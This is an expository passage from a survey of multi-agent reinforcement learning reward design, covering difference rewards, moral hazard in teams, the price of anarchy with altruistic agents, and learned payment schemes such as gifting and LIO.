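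This result applies only if each agent learns from its own reward. If the training algorithm adds the chefs' rewards together and gives both the total, moving a bonus from one chef to the other has no effect. Splitting the built-in bonuses equally didn't correct the reward for picking up invalid soups, and the chefs still delivered 1.20 invalid soups per episode, compared with 0.17 under the final reward.

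### Measuring incentives before training

Urgun and Gungor's method checks a new reward for such problems before any agent trains on it. For Overcooked, it simulates a single step from a recorded situation twice, once with a chef acting while its partner stands still and once with both standing still. The difference in the chef's reward shows whether the reward encourages the action. The researchers decide beforehand which actions the reward should encourage, such as starting a valid soup, and which it should discourage.

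A one-step comparison can't show which action is best in the long run, so the language model treats a mismatch as a possible fault. It changes the reward and tests each new version in short training runs. It then trains the more promising versions in full and keeps the one with the highest task return.

The researchers also applied the method to a foraging game, in which two agents must stand next to the same food to collect it. Each agent received a hand-written reward for approaching the food nearest to it. Suppose agent 1 is 2 steps from food A and 5 from food B, while agent 2 is 9 steps from A and 4 from B. The agents can meet soonest at B, after 5 steps. If agent 1 moves one step towards A and away from B, it receives a reward, although the agents now need 6 steps to meet. This reward is a difference in potentials, so it should leave the equilibria unchanged, but it can still draw the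 agents apart while they are learning.

The method checks whether each recorded move brought the agents closer to the food they could both reach soonest. Some moves took an agent towards its own nearest food but took the pair further from this shared target. The hand-written reward gave an average of 0.056 for these moves, while the revised reward penalised them by 0.010 and gave more for progress towards the shared target.

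The next table compares the average results on three tasks. In Asymmetric Advantages, another Overcooked layout, each chef has its own ingredients and serving counter but shares the pots. The foraging score is the fraction of the maximum return.

| Reward | Forced Coordination | Asymmetric Advantages | Foraging |
|---|---|---|---|
| Task reward only | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.704 |
| Hand-written bonuses, shared in Overcooked | 65.6 | 194.8 | 0.664 |
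| Language model with training records | 65.1 | 345.3 | 0.742 |
| Language model with tools | 37.3 | 372.1 | 0.747 |
| Language model with tools and incentive measurements | 87.2 | 380.4 | 0.882 |

The measurements led to the best average on every task, but the size of the benefit is uncertain. In Forced Coordination, the 95% confidence interval for the improvement over hand-written bonuses runs from −8.8 to 50.3. After twice as much training, the lead over the language model that had only training records shrank to 4.9, and that interval also includes zero. In Asymmetric Advantages, the language model without measurements found the problem with invalid soups by itself. The evidence that it matters who receives a bonus is much stronger, because changing the recipient determined whether the agents made regular deliveries or almost none.

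The researchers ran each search only once, evaluated each reward with five training runs, and used two agents and one language model throughout. They also designed the measurements by hand for each task, so a designer has to know which soups are worthless, or where the agents ought to meet, before the method can detect a reward that encourages the wrong thing.

### Agents that idle on a team reward

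If every agent receives the same team reward, agents that help others are always rewarded, but so are agents that contribute nothing. *Discovering Causality for Efficient Cooperation in Multi-Agent Environments* (2023) describes "lazy" agents that collect the reward for their teammates' performance. If working helps the team and carries no penalty, an agent would get more reward by working than by idling, but it may fail to learn this.

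*Value-Decomposition Networks For Cooperative Multi-Agent Learning* (Sunehag, Lever and colleagues, 2017) describes a two-player football team rewarded for the number of goals it scores. Once one player is the better scorer, a shot by the other usually lowers the team's expected score. The weaker player learns to avoid shooting, so it never improves. The researchers observed this kind of failure when a single learner controlled both agents. Agents that learn independently instead struggle with assigning credit for rewards, because they often cannot see what their teammates did.

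Sunehag and colleagues addressed both problems by training a separate value estimate for each agent, based on what that agent can see, so that the estimates add up to the team's expected reward. Across seven two-player tasks, this worked much better than independent learning or a single controller. However, in a task where agents had to fetch objects through one narrow corridor, one agent still idled unless the two shared network weights.

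Idle agents can also result from a detail of the training algorithm. Zhang, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Unlocking the Power of Multi-Agent LLM for Reasoning*, studied two language-model agents that solve mathematics problems together, one planning and the other carrying out the steps. After training with an existing method, the second agent often returned a blank response or copied the plan, and the pair's accuracy on a standard set of problems fell from 75.0% to 74.4%.

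Zhang and colleagues traced much of this to how the method averages over turns in a conversation. If a two-turn and a six-turn conversation earn the same reward, each turn in the shorter one has three times the weight. Conversations with an idle agent tend to be shorter, so training favours them. Removing the averaging reduced the problem but did not eliminate it. The researchers then added a reward for steps that influenced what came next, and they let the second agent discard its earlier work and start again. These changes raised accuracy to 78.4%.

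### Difference rewards

A more general answer is to reward each agent for the difference it makes. Wolpert and Tumer (2011), in *Collective Intelligence, Data Routing and Braess' Paradox*, a paper first published in 2002, define such a reward, now usually called a difference reward. If G is the group's total reward, agent i receives

D_i = G(all agents) − G(all agents except i).

An agent's difference reward is the team's total minus what the total would be if the agent's behaviour were replaced by a fixed default, such as doing nothing. Suppose three robots deliver 5, 4 and 0 parcels. A team reward gives each robot 9, including the idle one, while difference rewards give them 5, 4 and 0.

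If the idle robot starts delivering 2 parcels, both its team reward and its difference reward rise by 2. Any change in an agent's behavior changes both rewards equally, because the second term of the difference reward doesn't depend on what the agent does. But the difference reward is easier to learn from. If the other two robots deliver between 6 and 12 parcels depending on the day, that variation can easily hide the idle robot's contribution to a team reward, but it cancels out in the difference reward. In *Collective Intelligence for Control of Distributed Dynamical Systems*, agents repeatedly chose which night to visit a bar that is best when moderately full. They found the best pattern with either reward, but took 5 times as long with a team reward in one version of the problem and more than 30 times as long in another.

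Difference rewards can also correct a conflict of interest. Wolpert and Tumer describe an example of Braess's paradox, in which adding a road makes every journey worse. Six drivers travel between two towns on two equally good routes. With three drivers on each route, every driver has a travel cost of 83. If a shortcut then connects the routes and each driver minimises its own cost, two drivers end up on each original route and two on the shortcut, and everyone's cost rises to 92.

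The following table, calculated from the same road costs, shows what happens if one driver leaves the shortcut for an original route.

| Driver's choice | Driver's own cost | Total cost | Total cost without this driver | Difference reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stays on the shortcut | 92 | 552 | 399 | −153 |
| Moves to an original route | 93 | 524 | 399 | −125 |

Leaving the shortcut raises the driver's own cost by 1, so a selfish driver stays on it. But the driver's difference reward improves by 28, the amount the group saves. If the other driver on the shortcut then moves to the other original route, the total falls to 498, or 83 each, as before the shortcut existed. In simulations of data networks, Wolpert and Tumer found that costs were up to 32% higher when each router sent data along its own lowest-cost path than when routers learned from approximate difference rewards.

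A difference reward gives an agent the same preferences as a team reward, so it also preserves any bad equilibria. It subtracts from the team reward an amount that depends only on what the other agents do, and by Tewolde's result, this leaves the equilibria unchanged. Suppose two robots must lift a box together to earn anything. If neither lifts, each has a difference reward of zero and cannot improve it by lifting alone.

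The designer also needs to know what the group would have earned without the agent. Sunehag and colleagues consider this impractical in many settings because it requires knowledge of the whole system. Du and colleagues describe one alternative, COMA, a training method that learns to estimate the value of the agents' joint actions. It compares the estimate for the action an agent took with the average over the actions that agent might have taken, keeping the other agents' actions fixed.

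When an agent's contribution is a message, a designer can leave it out and run the task again. Li, Tian and colleagues (2026), in *Counterfactual Credit Policy Optimization for Multi-Agent Collaboration*, did this with two language-model agents, a Thinker that writes out reasoning and a Solver that gives the final answer. The Thinker's reward depends on how much better the Solver does with the Thinker's message than without it. This doesn't work for the Solver, because without it there is no answer to score.

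Compared with a shared reward, this raised accuracy on a set of 500 mathematics problems by 1.0 to 2.2 percentage points for four models. Results on other problem sets were mixed. On one set of competition problems, accuracy rose from 25% to 35% for one model but fell from 57.5% to 45% for another. Li and colleagues advise caution about small differences because they ran each version only once. Their method also needs extra computation to score the answers without the Thinker.

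### When a team must divide what it produces

Difference rewards need not add up to what the group earned. In Forced Coordination, neither chef can deliver a soup without the other, so a soup worth 20 gives each chef a difference reward of 20, for a total of 40. A designer who trains both chefs can give them 40 because training rewards are only numbers, but two owners dividing an actual payment of 20 can't each receive 20.

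The economist Bengt Holmstrom studied this problem for teams whose members choose how hard to work. Holmstrom (1982), in *Moral Hazard in Teams*, showed that if nobody can observe individual effort, a team that divides its whole output among its members cannot give all of them an incentive to work efficiently. Border (2004), in *Moral hazard in teams*, sets out a full proof. Each agent i chooses an effort aᵢ at a private cost vᵢ(aᵢ), and the team produces an output x. A sharing rule pays each agent an amount sᵢ(x) that depends only on the output, and the payments add up to x. The agent tries to maximise

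sᵢ(x) − vᵢ(aᵢ),

while the efficient choice of efforts maximises the output minus everyone's costs. Provided that more effort always raises output, and that the efficient choice requires every agent to work, no sharing rule makes that choice a Nash equilibrium. The proof also assumes that the returns to effort do not increase and that additional effort never becomes cheaper.

Suppose two robots each produce output worth 12 per hour, and running a robot for *a* hours costs its owner *a*². It is efficient to run each robot for 6 hours, because after that another hour costs more than 12. But if the owners split the output equally, each gets only 6 for every hour their own robot works, so they stop it after 3 hours. With ten robots, each owner would get 1.2 per hour and stop after 0.6 hours.

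A cleverer rule for dividing the output doesn't help. At the efficient level of effort, the burden of an agent's last bit of work about equals the output it adds. To stop an agent from skipping work that would add 1 to the output, the rule must therefore cut that agent's pay by about 1. Since pay depends only on the total output, it falls by the same amount whoever skipped the work, so every agent's pay must fall by about 1. With ten agents, total pay would have to fall by about 10 when output fell by 1. But if the payments always add up to the output, total pay can fall by only 1.

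The team can avoid the problem if it doesn't have to pay out everything it produces. In the two-robot example, the efficient output is 144, and 6 hours of work cost each owner 36. An outside principal could pay each owner 50 if output reaches 144 and nothing otherwise. If one robot works 6 hours, the other owner gains 14 by doing the same and gains nothing by doing less. But if one robot doesn't work, the other would have to work 12 hours, at a cost of 144, to earn 50, so neither working is also an equilibrium. Rasmusen (1987), in *Moral hazard in risk-averse teams*, adds that contracts of this kind do not generally produce efficient effort when agents are risk-averse.

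*Moral Hazard in Multi-Agent Language Models* (2026) mentions monitoring and penalties as other possible solutions. A simpler solution for a designer who trains all the agents is to set each agent's training reward to the full output minus that agent's own costs. The best choice for each robot is then 6 hours.

### Which costs the agents share

Full reward sharing can also produce efficient effort, even though it leaves the total reward unchanged. Suppose each robot's game reward is half the output minus its own costs. If the robots share these rewards equally, each trains on half the total surplus, which is the output minus both robots' costs. This reward is highest when the surplus is highest, so each works 6 hours. This doesn't contradict Holmstrom's theorem, which assumes that payments can depend only on the output, because these transfers also depend on each robot's costs.

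The result is different if the robots share the output but not the costs. The table compares three arrangements, assuming a robot can work at most 10 hours.

| Where each robot's costs count | Hours each | Output | Total costs | Surplus |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| In the shared reward | 6 | 144 | 72 | 72 |
| Only in its own reward | 3 | 72 | 18 | 54 |
| In neither robot's reward | 10 | 240 | 200 | 40 |

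If each robot bears its own costs but receives only half of the output, it works too little. If the designer leaves the costs out of the rewards, the robots work as long as they can, and the group is worse off than when they work too little. The sum of training rewards would be highest in this case, because it includes the output of 240 but not the costs of 200.

Partial reward exchange produces an outcome between no sharing and the efficient outcome. If the game reward includes costs and each robot keeps a share s of its reward, each works 3/s hours, which is 4 hours at s = 0.75 and 6 hours at s = 0.5.

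In Clean Up, an agent that cleans mainly gives up the apples it could have picked instead. This already lowers its game reward, so sharing rewards accounts for the loss. Electricity and wear on a real robot would count only if the designer included them in the reward. When the robots have different owners, someone also has to verify these costs. If two robots share rewards equally, an owner who overstates costs by 10 gains 5 at the other owner's expense.

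## How altruistic rewards can leave a group worse off

Even agents that share every reward and penalty can settle into an outcome worse than the one selfish agents would have reached. This can happen because each agent takes the others' behaviour as given and changes its own only when that change alone helps the group. Research on traffic and other shared resources shows how much harm this can do, and under what conditions it does none.

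### Comparing equilibria with the best outcome

This research usually measures costs, such as travel time, instead of rewards. The social cost is the sum of all agents' costs. The price of anarchy is the social cost of the worst Nash equilibrium divided by the lowest possible social cost, and the price of stability is the same ratio for the best equilibrium. For a class of games, each of these ratios is the largest value that any game in the class can have. The perversity index is the social cost of the worst equilibrium with altruists present divided by the social cost when everyone is selfish, so a value above 1 means that altruism can do harm.

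Chen, de Keijzer and colleagues (2011), in *The Robust Price of Anarchy of Altruistic Games*, give each agent i the training cost

(1 − α) × Cᵢ + α × C,

where Cᵢ is the agent's own cost, C is the social cost and α lies between 0 and 1. Since C includes the agent's own cost, that cost has a total weight of 1 and each co-player's cost has a weight of α. Reward exchange produces the same preferences, apart from a scaling factor, and α = 1 corresponds to a common reward. The results below therefore apply to reward exchange too.

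### Stuck in a bad equilibrium

In a linear congestion game, each agent chooses a set of resources, such as the roads on a route, and the delay on each resource rises in a straight line with the number of agents using it. If all agents have the same α, the price of anarchy is exactly

(5 + 4α)/(2 + α).

The price of anarchy, which compares the worst equilibrium with the best possible outcome, rises from 2.5 for selfish agents to 2.8 at α = 0.5 and 3 at α = 1, so the worst equilibrium gets worse as agents become more altruistic.

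Chen and colleagues use a three-agent game to prove that the bound is tight. Each agent has its own bridge and its own lane. In the version for fully altruistic agents, the delay on a bridge is twice the number of agents using it, and the delay on a lane equals the number using it. Each agent can take a direct route over its own bridge and lane, or a detour over the other two agents' bridges and the next agent's lane.

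| Routes | Agent 1's cost | Agent 2's cost | Agent 3's cost | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All direct | 3 | 3 | 3 | 9 |
| All on detours | 9 | 9 | 9 | 27 |
| Only agent 1 direct | 8 | 9 | 10 | 27 |
| Agents 1 and 2 direct | 6 | 5 | 10 | 21 |

If all three are on detours, agent 1 can save 1 by switching to its direct route, but agent 3 loses 1 as a result. A selfish agent would switch. The direct route is a dominant strategy for selfish agents in this game, so they reach the best total of 9. A fully altruistic agent has no reason to switch, because the total stays at 27. It falls only when a second agent switches too.

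An indifferent agent might still switch by chance, and the others would then follow. But the trap can exist without a tie. If each bridge user adds 1.9 to the delay instead of 2, a single switch raises the total from 25.8 to 25.9, so altruists have a reason to stay on their detours even though the best total is only 8.7. Agents with α = 0.5 would escape this particular trap, since each would count its own saving in full and the other agent's loss at half weight. The bound of 2.8 means they can get stuck in other games.

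Altruism also improves the best equilibrium. If α = 1, the optimum is always an equilibrium, because no agent can lower a total that is already as low as possible. Chen and colleagues prove that the price of stability is at most 2/(1 + α), a bound that falls from 2 to 1 as α rises from 0 to 1. (The actual value for selfish agents is about 1.58.) Altruistic agents may therefore have both better and worse equilibria than selfish ones, and their starting point and learning method affect which equilibrium they reach.

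The upper bounds on the price of anarchy also apply to some learning agents that never settle on fixed choices. If each agent learns well enough that no single fixed choice would have given it a lower average training cost, the average social cost is at most the same multiple of the optimum. For fully altruistic agents in a linear congestion game, that multiple is 3. This is a worst-case bound and doesn't predict how well such learners will usually do.

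### The effect depends on the game

Altruism can do much more damage when agents split the cost of what they use. Suppose ten agents with α = 0.5 share a server that costs 20, so each pays 2, although a server costing 1 would work equally well. An agent that moves to the cheaper server pays only 1, but the others still have to pay 20 for the old one, so the total rises to 21. The agent's training cost, which is its own cost plus half of the others' costs, is 11 whether it moves or stays, so it has no incentive to move, while a selfish agent would move because its own cost falls.

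With n agents, the price of anarchy in these cost-sharing games is n/(1 − α). For ten agents, it is 10 if they are selfish and 20 at α = 0.5, and it grows without limit as α approaches 1. A fully altruistic agent would never be the first to leave, however expensive the old server was, because leaving adds the cost of a second server to the group's total. The bound on the cost of the best equilibrium again falls with altruism, from about 2.9 times the optimum for ten selfish agents to about 2.0 times at α = 0.5.

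In some games altruism makes no difference to the worst case. Suppose robot A can clean room 1 or room 2, while robot B can clean room 1 or do nothing. If A cleans room 1 and B does nothing, one room is clean. Neither robot can improve on this alone, because if A moves to room 2, room 1 stays dirty, and if B joins A in room 1, room 2 stays dirty. In the best outcome, A cleans room 2 and B cleans room 1, so both rooms are clean. Chen and colleagues prove that in a class of games where agents' contributions overlap in this way, the price of anarchy is 2 whatever the agents' levels of altruism.

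Altruism helps when every agent picks one resource from the same list, as when identical jobs choose among machines. With linear delays, the price of anarchy is 4/(3 + α), which falls from 4/3 to 1 as the level of altruism α rises from 0 to 1. It also falls if some agents are fully altruistic and the rest are selfish, and is at most 1.2 if the two groups are the same size. But these results assume that agents don't randomise. If ten agents each choose at random among ten identical machines, the expected social cost is 19, compared with 10 if each uses a different machine. Choosing at random is an equilibrium at any level of altruism, because every machine is equally good for an agent when the others choose at random.

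Agents may also care about some co-players more than others. Bilò (2013), in *On Linear Congestion Games with Altruistic Social Context*, proved that the price of anarchy in linear congestion games is then 17/3 (about 5.7) if no agent weights a co-player's cost above its own. This is worse than the 2.5 for selfish agents and the 3 for agents that all share fully. Such a result is possible even when any two agents either share fully or ignore each other. Targeted transfers, which let agents keep more of their own reward in some games, could therefore lead to worse equilibria in others.

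If agents can weight others' costs above their own, the price of anarchy has no upper limit. Bilò reports that in the machine-choice game, altruism helps until an agent gives each co-player's cost 7/3 the weight of its own. Beyond that weight, the worst equilibrium is worse than it is for selfish agents.

### Altruistic drivers among selfish ones

Most of the harm so far has come from altruists getting stuck together. In *Partial Altruism is Worse than Complete Selfishness in Nonatomic Congestion Games*, Brown (2020) studies a different problem, in which selfish agents take the room that altruists make for others. The paper models traffic as a continuous flow in which each driver is a negligible part. If all drivers are altruistic, every equilibrium is optimal on any road network, so harm requires a mixture of altruistic and selfish drivers.

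In an example based on Brown's proof, drivers choose among three routes. An altruistic driver counts its own travel time plus the delay it causes others. On route 2, both the travel time and the delay are 2x, where x is the fraction of traffic on that route.

| Route | Travel time | Cost counted by an altruist | Who can use it |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 2 | Everyone |
| 2 | 2x | 4x | Everyone |
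| 3 | 1 | 1 | Only half of the drivers |

If everyone is selfish, the drivers who can't use route 3 take route 2, and the rest take route 3. Every journey then takes 1, and no other arrangement gives a lower average.

If the drivers who can't use route 3 become altruistic, they can leave route 2 for route 1 to reduce congestion for others. The selfish drivers then move from route 3 to route 2. The altruists' journeys take 2 and the selfish drivers' still take 1, so the average rises to 1.5 and nobody benefits. Leaving route 2 would have saved other drivers time if nobody had taken the altruists' place, but the altruists' training objective does not account for how others respond.

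This outcome depends on a tie. With half the traffic on route 2, an altruist counts a cost of 2 on either route, so there is also an equilibrium in which the altruists stay on route 2 and the average time is 1. The perversity index is 1.5 because it uses the worse equilibrium. But a small change can remove the better one. If route 1 takes 1.9 instead of 2, all the altruists leave route 2 in the only equilibrium, and the average time is 1.45. If route 1 takes 2.1, they all stay and do no harm.

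Brown proves that in series-parallel networks, where roads are joined end to end or side by side, the perversity index is at most 1 + p/2 if travel times are polynomials of degree p. The index reaches this limit when half the traffic is altruistic. For linear travel times (p = 1), the limit is 1.5, higher than the price of anarchy for selfish drivers, which is 4/3. For p = 4, the limit is 3 and the price of anarchy is about 2.15. The possible harm is smaller when either type of driver is rare. For example, if travel times are linear and a tenth of drivers are altruistic, altruism can raise the average travel time by at most 10%.

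### When altruists cannot do harm

Opening route 3 to the altruists removes the problem in Brown's example. They would take it instead of route 1, and the average would stay at 1. The average would fall below 1 if more than half of the drivers were altruistic, and would be 0.875 if three quarters were.

Hill and Brown (2024) prove a more general result in *Altruism Improves Congestion in Series-Parallel Nonatomic Congestion Games*. Replacing selfish drivers with altruists never increases total travel time on a series-parallel network if all drivers have access to the same routes and can combine the roads in every way the network allows.

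The second condition is easy to overlook. In one of Hill and Brown's examples, drivers either pass through two stages, choosing one of two roads at each, or take a bypass. One of the four combinations of roads is closed to everyone. When half of the drivers become altruistic, they take the bypass, the selfish drivers crowd onto another combination, and the total travel time rises from 4 to 5. On networks that are not series-parallel, altruism can do harm even if all drivers have equal access.

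In *Conditions for Altruistic Perversity in Two-Strategy Population Games*, Hill, Brown and Paarporn (2024) look for similar conditions outside traffic. In their games, a large population chooses between cooperating and defecting, and payoffs depend on the fraction that cooperates. Altruists choose whichever action would increase the average payoff. They can do harm only if there are enough of them and the average payoff is a convex function of the fraction that cooperates, meaning that each additional cooperator changes the average payoff by more than the one before.

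Their example is a Prisoner's Dilemma that pays 21 for mutual cooperation, 20 for mutual defection, 22 for defecting against a cooperator and 1 for cooperating with a defector. If a fraction u of the population cooperates, the average payoff is

20 − 17u + 18u².

Selfish agents all defect and get a payoff of 20. The first cooperators lower the average payoff, which reaches a minimum of about 16 when 47% cooperate and then rises to 21 when everyone does. At the minimum, altruists are indifferent between cooperating and defecting, so if at least 47% of the population is altruistic, there is an equilibrium at this point, with an average payoff 20% lower than under universal defection.

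Learning agents are unlikely to stay at this minimum, though, because any small disturbance moves them away from it. If slightly more than 47% cooperated, altruists would increase the average by cooperating, and if slightly fewer did, they would increase it by defecting. In the Prisoner's Dilemma used earlier, with payoffs of 3, 0, 4 and 1, every cooperator adds the same amount to the average, so altruists always cooperate and can't do harm.

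### Learning agents with different social preferences

The ratios above describe the worst equilibrium in the worst game of a class. Experiments with learning agents give a better idea of typical behaviour, although they cover only a few games.

*Social diversity and social preferences in mixed-motive reinforcement learning* tests social value orientation, the penalty described earlier for missing a target division of reward. Each agent's target is an angle. At 0° the target is for the agent to get all the reward, at 45° it is an equal division, and at 90° it is for others to get all the reward. The researchers trained populations of 30 agents, five playing at a time, in Clean Up and HarvestPatch, a game similar to Commons Harvest. In the table, an equality of 1 means that all agents earned the same.

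| Population | HarvestPatch total | HarvestPatch equality | Clean Up total | Clean Up equality |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All at 0° | 588 | 0.90 | −10 | 0.16 |
| All at 45° | 666 | 0.97 | 1 | 0.54 |
| Mixed, average 45° | 764 | 0.95 | 6 | 0.38 |
| Mixed, average 75° | 1,168 | 0.76 | 1,939 | 0.87 |
| All at 90° | 1,553 | 0.29 | 564 | 0.41 |

The fully altruistic populations earned more in total than the selfish ones in both games, so they showed no sign of the harm that the worst-case results allow. But a few agents received most of the reward. Even when every agent wants the others to have the apples, some agents must eat them for the group to earn anything, and a minority specialised in this while most learned to help. Mixed populations with an average of 75° divided the reward more evenly, and in Clean Up they earned more than three times as much as the fully altruistic ones.

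The researchers attribute this to diversity, but they didn't train a population with every agent at 75°, so the lower average angle could explain part or all of the difference. At an average of 45°, where they trained both mixed and uniform populations, mixing made little difference compared with the variation between runs. Angles also varied fairly little within the mixed populations, with standard deviations of about 6° to 11°, so the populations averaging 75° contained no truly selfish agents. In the two of these populations they examined closely, agents with higher angles cleaned more and were more likely to leave the last apple in a patch. An owner would therefore have reason to prefer a lower angle for its own agent.

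*Modeling human reputation-seeking behavior in a spatio-temporally complex public good provision game* (2025) recounts an experiment in the game Clean Up in which Hughes and colleagues prevented some agents (defectors) from cleaning and gave the others (cooperators) a small group reward. Groups of five cooperators did better than groups of five defectors. But a defector grouped with four cooperators earned more than a cooperator in the same position, so each member of a cooperating group could gain by defecting.

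Prosocial co-players seem able to teach a selfish agent to cooperate in some games but not others. Madhushani, Leibo and colleagues (2023), in *Heterogeneous Social Value Orientation Leads to Meaningful Diversity in Sequential Social Dilemmas*, trained selfish agents alongside co-players with a range of social preferences. In games resembling the Stag Hunt and Chicken, the selfish agents learned to adapt to their partners, which helped them play with unfamiliar ones. In a game resembling the Prisoner's Dilemma, they learned the same policy for every partner and did poorly with new ones. Peysakhovich and Lerer also found that adding one prosocial agent made good outcomes more likely in more complex versions of the Stag Hunt, including games that agents learned from images. Hunting together is already an equilibrium in the Stag Hunt, so a selfish agent may need only a reliable partner to cooperate.

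### A bonus only when both sides cooperate

Altruists in the routing example give way even if selfish drivers take all the benefit. The bonus that Perera and colleagues gave household energy agents depends instead on signs that both sides have cooperated. An agent can calculate it from total demand and prices alone, so households don't have to reveal their preferences.

In one example, two households each want to run an appliance for ten hours at the same time. Together they push up the price of electricity, and each pays $500. If one moved its appliance by ten hours, each would pay $250 for electricity, and the inconvenience would cost the one that moved $300. The total would fall from $1,000 to $800, but the household that moved would be worse off, at $550. Moving by a single hour would also leave it worse off, at $505. In simulations with six households, the highest total cost when agents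 learned to reduce only their own costs was more than double the highest under optimal scheduling.

In the simplified game described earlier, moving costs a household 1 + p. With p = 0.5, taking turns lowers the average cost per household from 1 to 0.75. In simulations where more successful strategies spread, the bonus led populations to take turns even at low discount factors.

The households do not share the saving equally, because the one that moves first bears its cost earlier. The table, calculated from the payoffs with p = 0.5, shows each household's discounted average cost without the bonus. If they never took turns, each would have a cost of 1.

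| Discount factor | Household that moves first | Other household |
|---|---|---|
| 0.95 | 0.77 | 0.73 |
| 0.51 | 0.99 | 0.51 |
| 0.30 | 1.15 | 0.35 |

This helps explain what happened when only one of two populations had the bonus. Agents with the bonus were more likely to move first, so at low discount factors, households without it benefited more. Perera and colleagues still conclude that adopting the bonus is worthwhile, because both sides had lower costs than when nobody had it. But at a discount factor of 0.51, a household that moves first saves less than 1%, while the other saves almost half.

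When the discount factor is below p, as in the last row, the household that moves first is worse off than if neither had cooperated. Taking turns is then not an equilibrium of the original game, but it becomes one if both agents receive a large enough bonus. Perera and colleagues state that the bonus leaves the equilibria unchanged, but for this strategy that is true only when the discount factor is above p. The group still saves 25%, but an owner who looked only at the training reward would not see that their household was losing money.

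If only one household has the bonus in this situation, the requirement that both cooperate gives that household some protection. The household without the bonus does best by never moving, so the other stops receiving the bonus and has no reason to keep moving. Perera and colleagues' evidence on partial adoption comes from simulations of how strategies spread, in which agents choose among three fixed rules. These simulations do not show whether reinforcement learning agents with the bonus would stop moving soon enough to avoid exploitation.

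## Gifts, learned incentives and contracts between agents

Perera and colleagues fixed their bonus before training, so the household agents could only respond to it. In other schemes, agents decide what to pay one another, and each can get a better deal by changing its payments. Suppose again that each agent in the Prisoner's Dilemma promises to pay the other 2 for cooperating, so both cooperate and earn 3. If one agent cuts its promise to 1.1, the other still does best by cooperating, but the first now earns 3.9 and the other only 2.1.

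### Gifts

The simplest scheme is gifting, which Lupu and Precup introduced in 2020 and which gives agents an extra action that sends reward to others. Chelărescu (2021) reports in *Mitigating Exploitation caused by Incentivization in Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* that gifts can come out of the giver's own reward or from a separate budget, and that taking them from the giver's reward has worked best. Gifts from a separate budget add to the total reward without reducing the giver's, so training rewards can rise even if game rewards do not.

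Wang, Beliaev and colleagues (2021), in *Emergent Prosociality in Multi-Agent Games Through Gifting*, studied gifts that the giver pays for. If each of N agents gives away an amount g, agent i's reward changes by

−g_i + (the sum of the other agents' gifts)/(N − 1).

A gift lowers the giver's own reward by the full amount, whatever the other agents do. Giving nothing is therefore always better in a single-round game, and Wang and colleagues proved that allowing gifts leaves the game's equilibria unchanged, with no gifts in any of them. Gifts of this kind therefore cannot make agents cooperate in a single round of the Prisoner's Dilemma.

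Gifts can still affect which equilibrium agents reach in a Stag Hunt. In the version tested, two agents get 2 each if both hunt, and an agent that forages always gets 1. An agent that hunts alone gets −2, −6 or −10, depending on the level of risk. The agents were Q-learners with neural networks and could give 10 or nothing. The table shows how many of 1,024 training runs ended with every agent hunting.

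| Game | Without gifts | With gifts |
|---|---|---|
| Low risk (−2) | 25.4% | 22.0% |
| Medium risk (−6) | 8.6% | 21.4% |
| High risk (−10) | 0.0% | 19.0% |
| Medium risk, four agents | 5.1% | 7.4% |
| Medium risk, ten rounds | 0.0% | 19.7% |

Gifts helped most when hunting alone carried a large penalty, but even then about four in five runs failed to reach the better equilibrium. In one run that began with frequent gifts, the agents gave less and less often and ended up hunting together without giving anything.

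Wang and colleagues suggest that a gift makes hunting less risky for the recipient. But in a single round, agents choose their gifts and actions at the same time, so the recipient gets the same gift whether it hunts or forages. The effect must come from the way agents learn. In the researchers' mathematical model of learning, an agent's own gifts lower its average reward, so hunting and foraging without giving a gift both become better than average. The update then favours whichever of these the agent already does more often. At medium risk, hunting is worthwhile only if the co-player hunts more than seven times in eight, so this effect can help agents that hunt often, but slightly less often than that.

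### Learning what to pay

A payment may change what the recipient learns to do, but the payer sees the benefit only in later episodes. Ordinary reinforcement learning credits an action with the rewards that follow in the same episode, so it tends to miss this benefit. Yang, Li and colleagues (2020), in *Learning to Incentivize Other Learning Agents*, designed an agent, called LIO, that takes the recipient's learning into account. Training repeats four steps:

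1. The agents play an episode. Each agent's training reward is its game reward plus any payments from others.
2. The agents update their policies.
3. They play a new episode with the updated policies.
4. Each payer adjusts its payments to increase its own game reward in the new episode, minus α times what it paid in the first one.

To make the last adjustment, the payer estimates how its payments changed the recipient's policy and how that change affected the payer's own reward. Suppose the recipient in the Prisoner's Dilemma cooperates with probability q. If the payer raises its offer for cooperating by 1, the recipient's next update raises q by an additional β, where β is the recipient's learning rate. The extra cooperation earns the payer 3β, but the higher offer adds q to the expected payment, which costs the payer αq. The payer therefore raises its offer while 3β exceeds αq. With β =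 0.1 and α = 0.5, it starts to lower the offer once the recipient cooperates more than 60% of the time.

Yang and colleagues proved that two LIO agents learn to cooperate in a repeated Prisoner's Dilemma if they can calculate these effects exactly. They also tested the method in a game called Escape Room, where an agent earns 10 for leaving through a door, but the door opens only while another agent pulls a lever. The agent pulling the lever loses 1. Pairs of LIO agents came close to the maximum combined reward of 9. Independent learners ended up with a negative total, and learners with an ordinary gift action succeeded only in some runs.

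In a two-agent version of Clean Up, one LIO agent learned to clean the river while the other picked almost all the apples and paid the cleaner. Together they collected nearly as many apples as a single controller trained on the total, and more than inequity-averse agents. For much of training, the picker paid more for successful cleaning than for firing the cleaning beam and missing. Towards the end, it also paid for misses. Yang and colleagues suggest that the picker had forgotten the difference because its partner no longer missed. A new partner could have collected payments without cleaning anything.

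### When the payments stop

LIO agents can exploit learners that don't choose payments of their own. Yang and colleagues paired a LIO agent with an independent learner in a Prisoner's Dilemma that gives each agent −1 for mutual cooperation and −2 for mutual defection. If only one agent defects, it gets 0 and the other gets −3. The LIO agent learned to defect while paying the other to cooperate. The total game reward was about −3, better than the −4 from mutual defection, but the cooperator's share was about −3 instead of −2. It would need a payment of at least 1 per round to do as well as under mutual defection.

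Chelărescu showed that an agent that pays another for help may stop paying. In a version of Escape Room with a door reward of 1.1, independent learners stayed where they were and earned 0. When two LIO agents played, one learned that it could stop paying the other without losing its help. It ended up keeping the whole door reward, while its partner continued to pull the lever at a loss.

Chelărescu then gave agents an action that rejects payments. This reduced the exploitation, but it also ended the cooperation, and both agents went back to staying where they were. Only a narrow range of payments could benefit both agents in this game. The agent at the lever needs at least 1 to break even, and the agent at the door can give at most 1.1 without losing out. With the original door reward of 10, any payment between 1 and 10 would leave both better off than doing nothing.

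An agent that rewards others can also end up worse off. In Clean Up, Chelărescu found that a LIO agent picking apples gave the cleaner so much reward that it ended up with −60, while the cleaner earned 100. Their total was 40, compared with about 10 for two independent learners, who earned about 5 each. When the apple picker tried to give less, the cleaner stopped cleaning.

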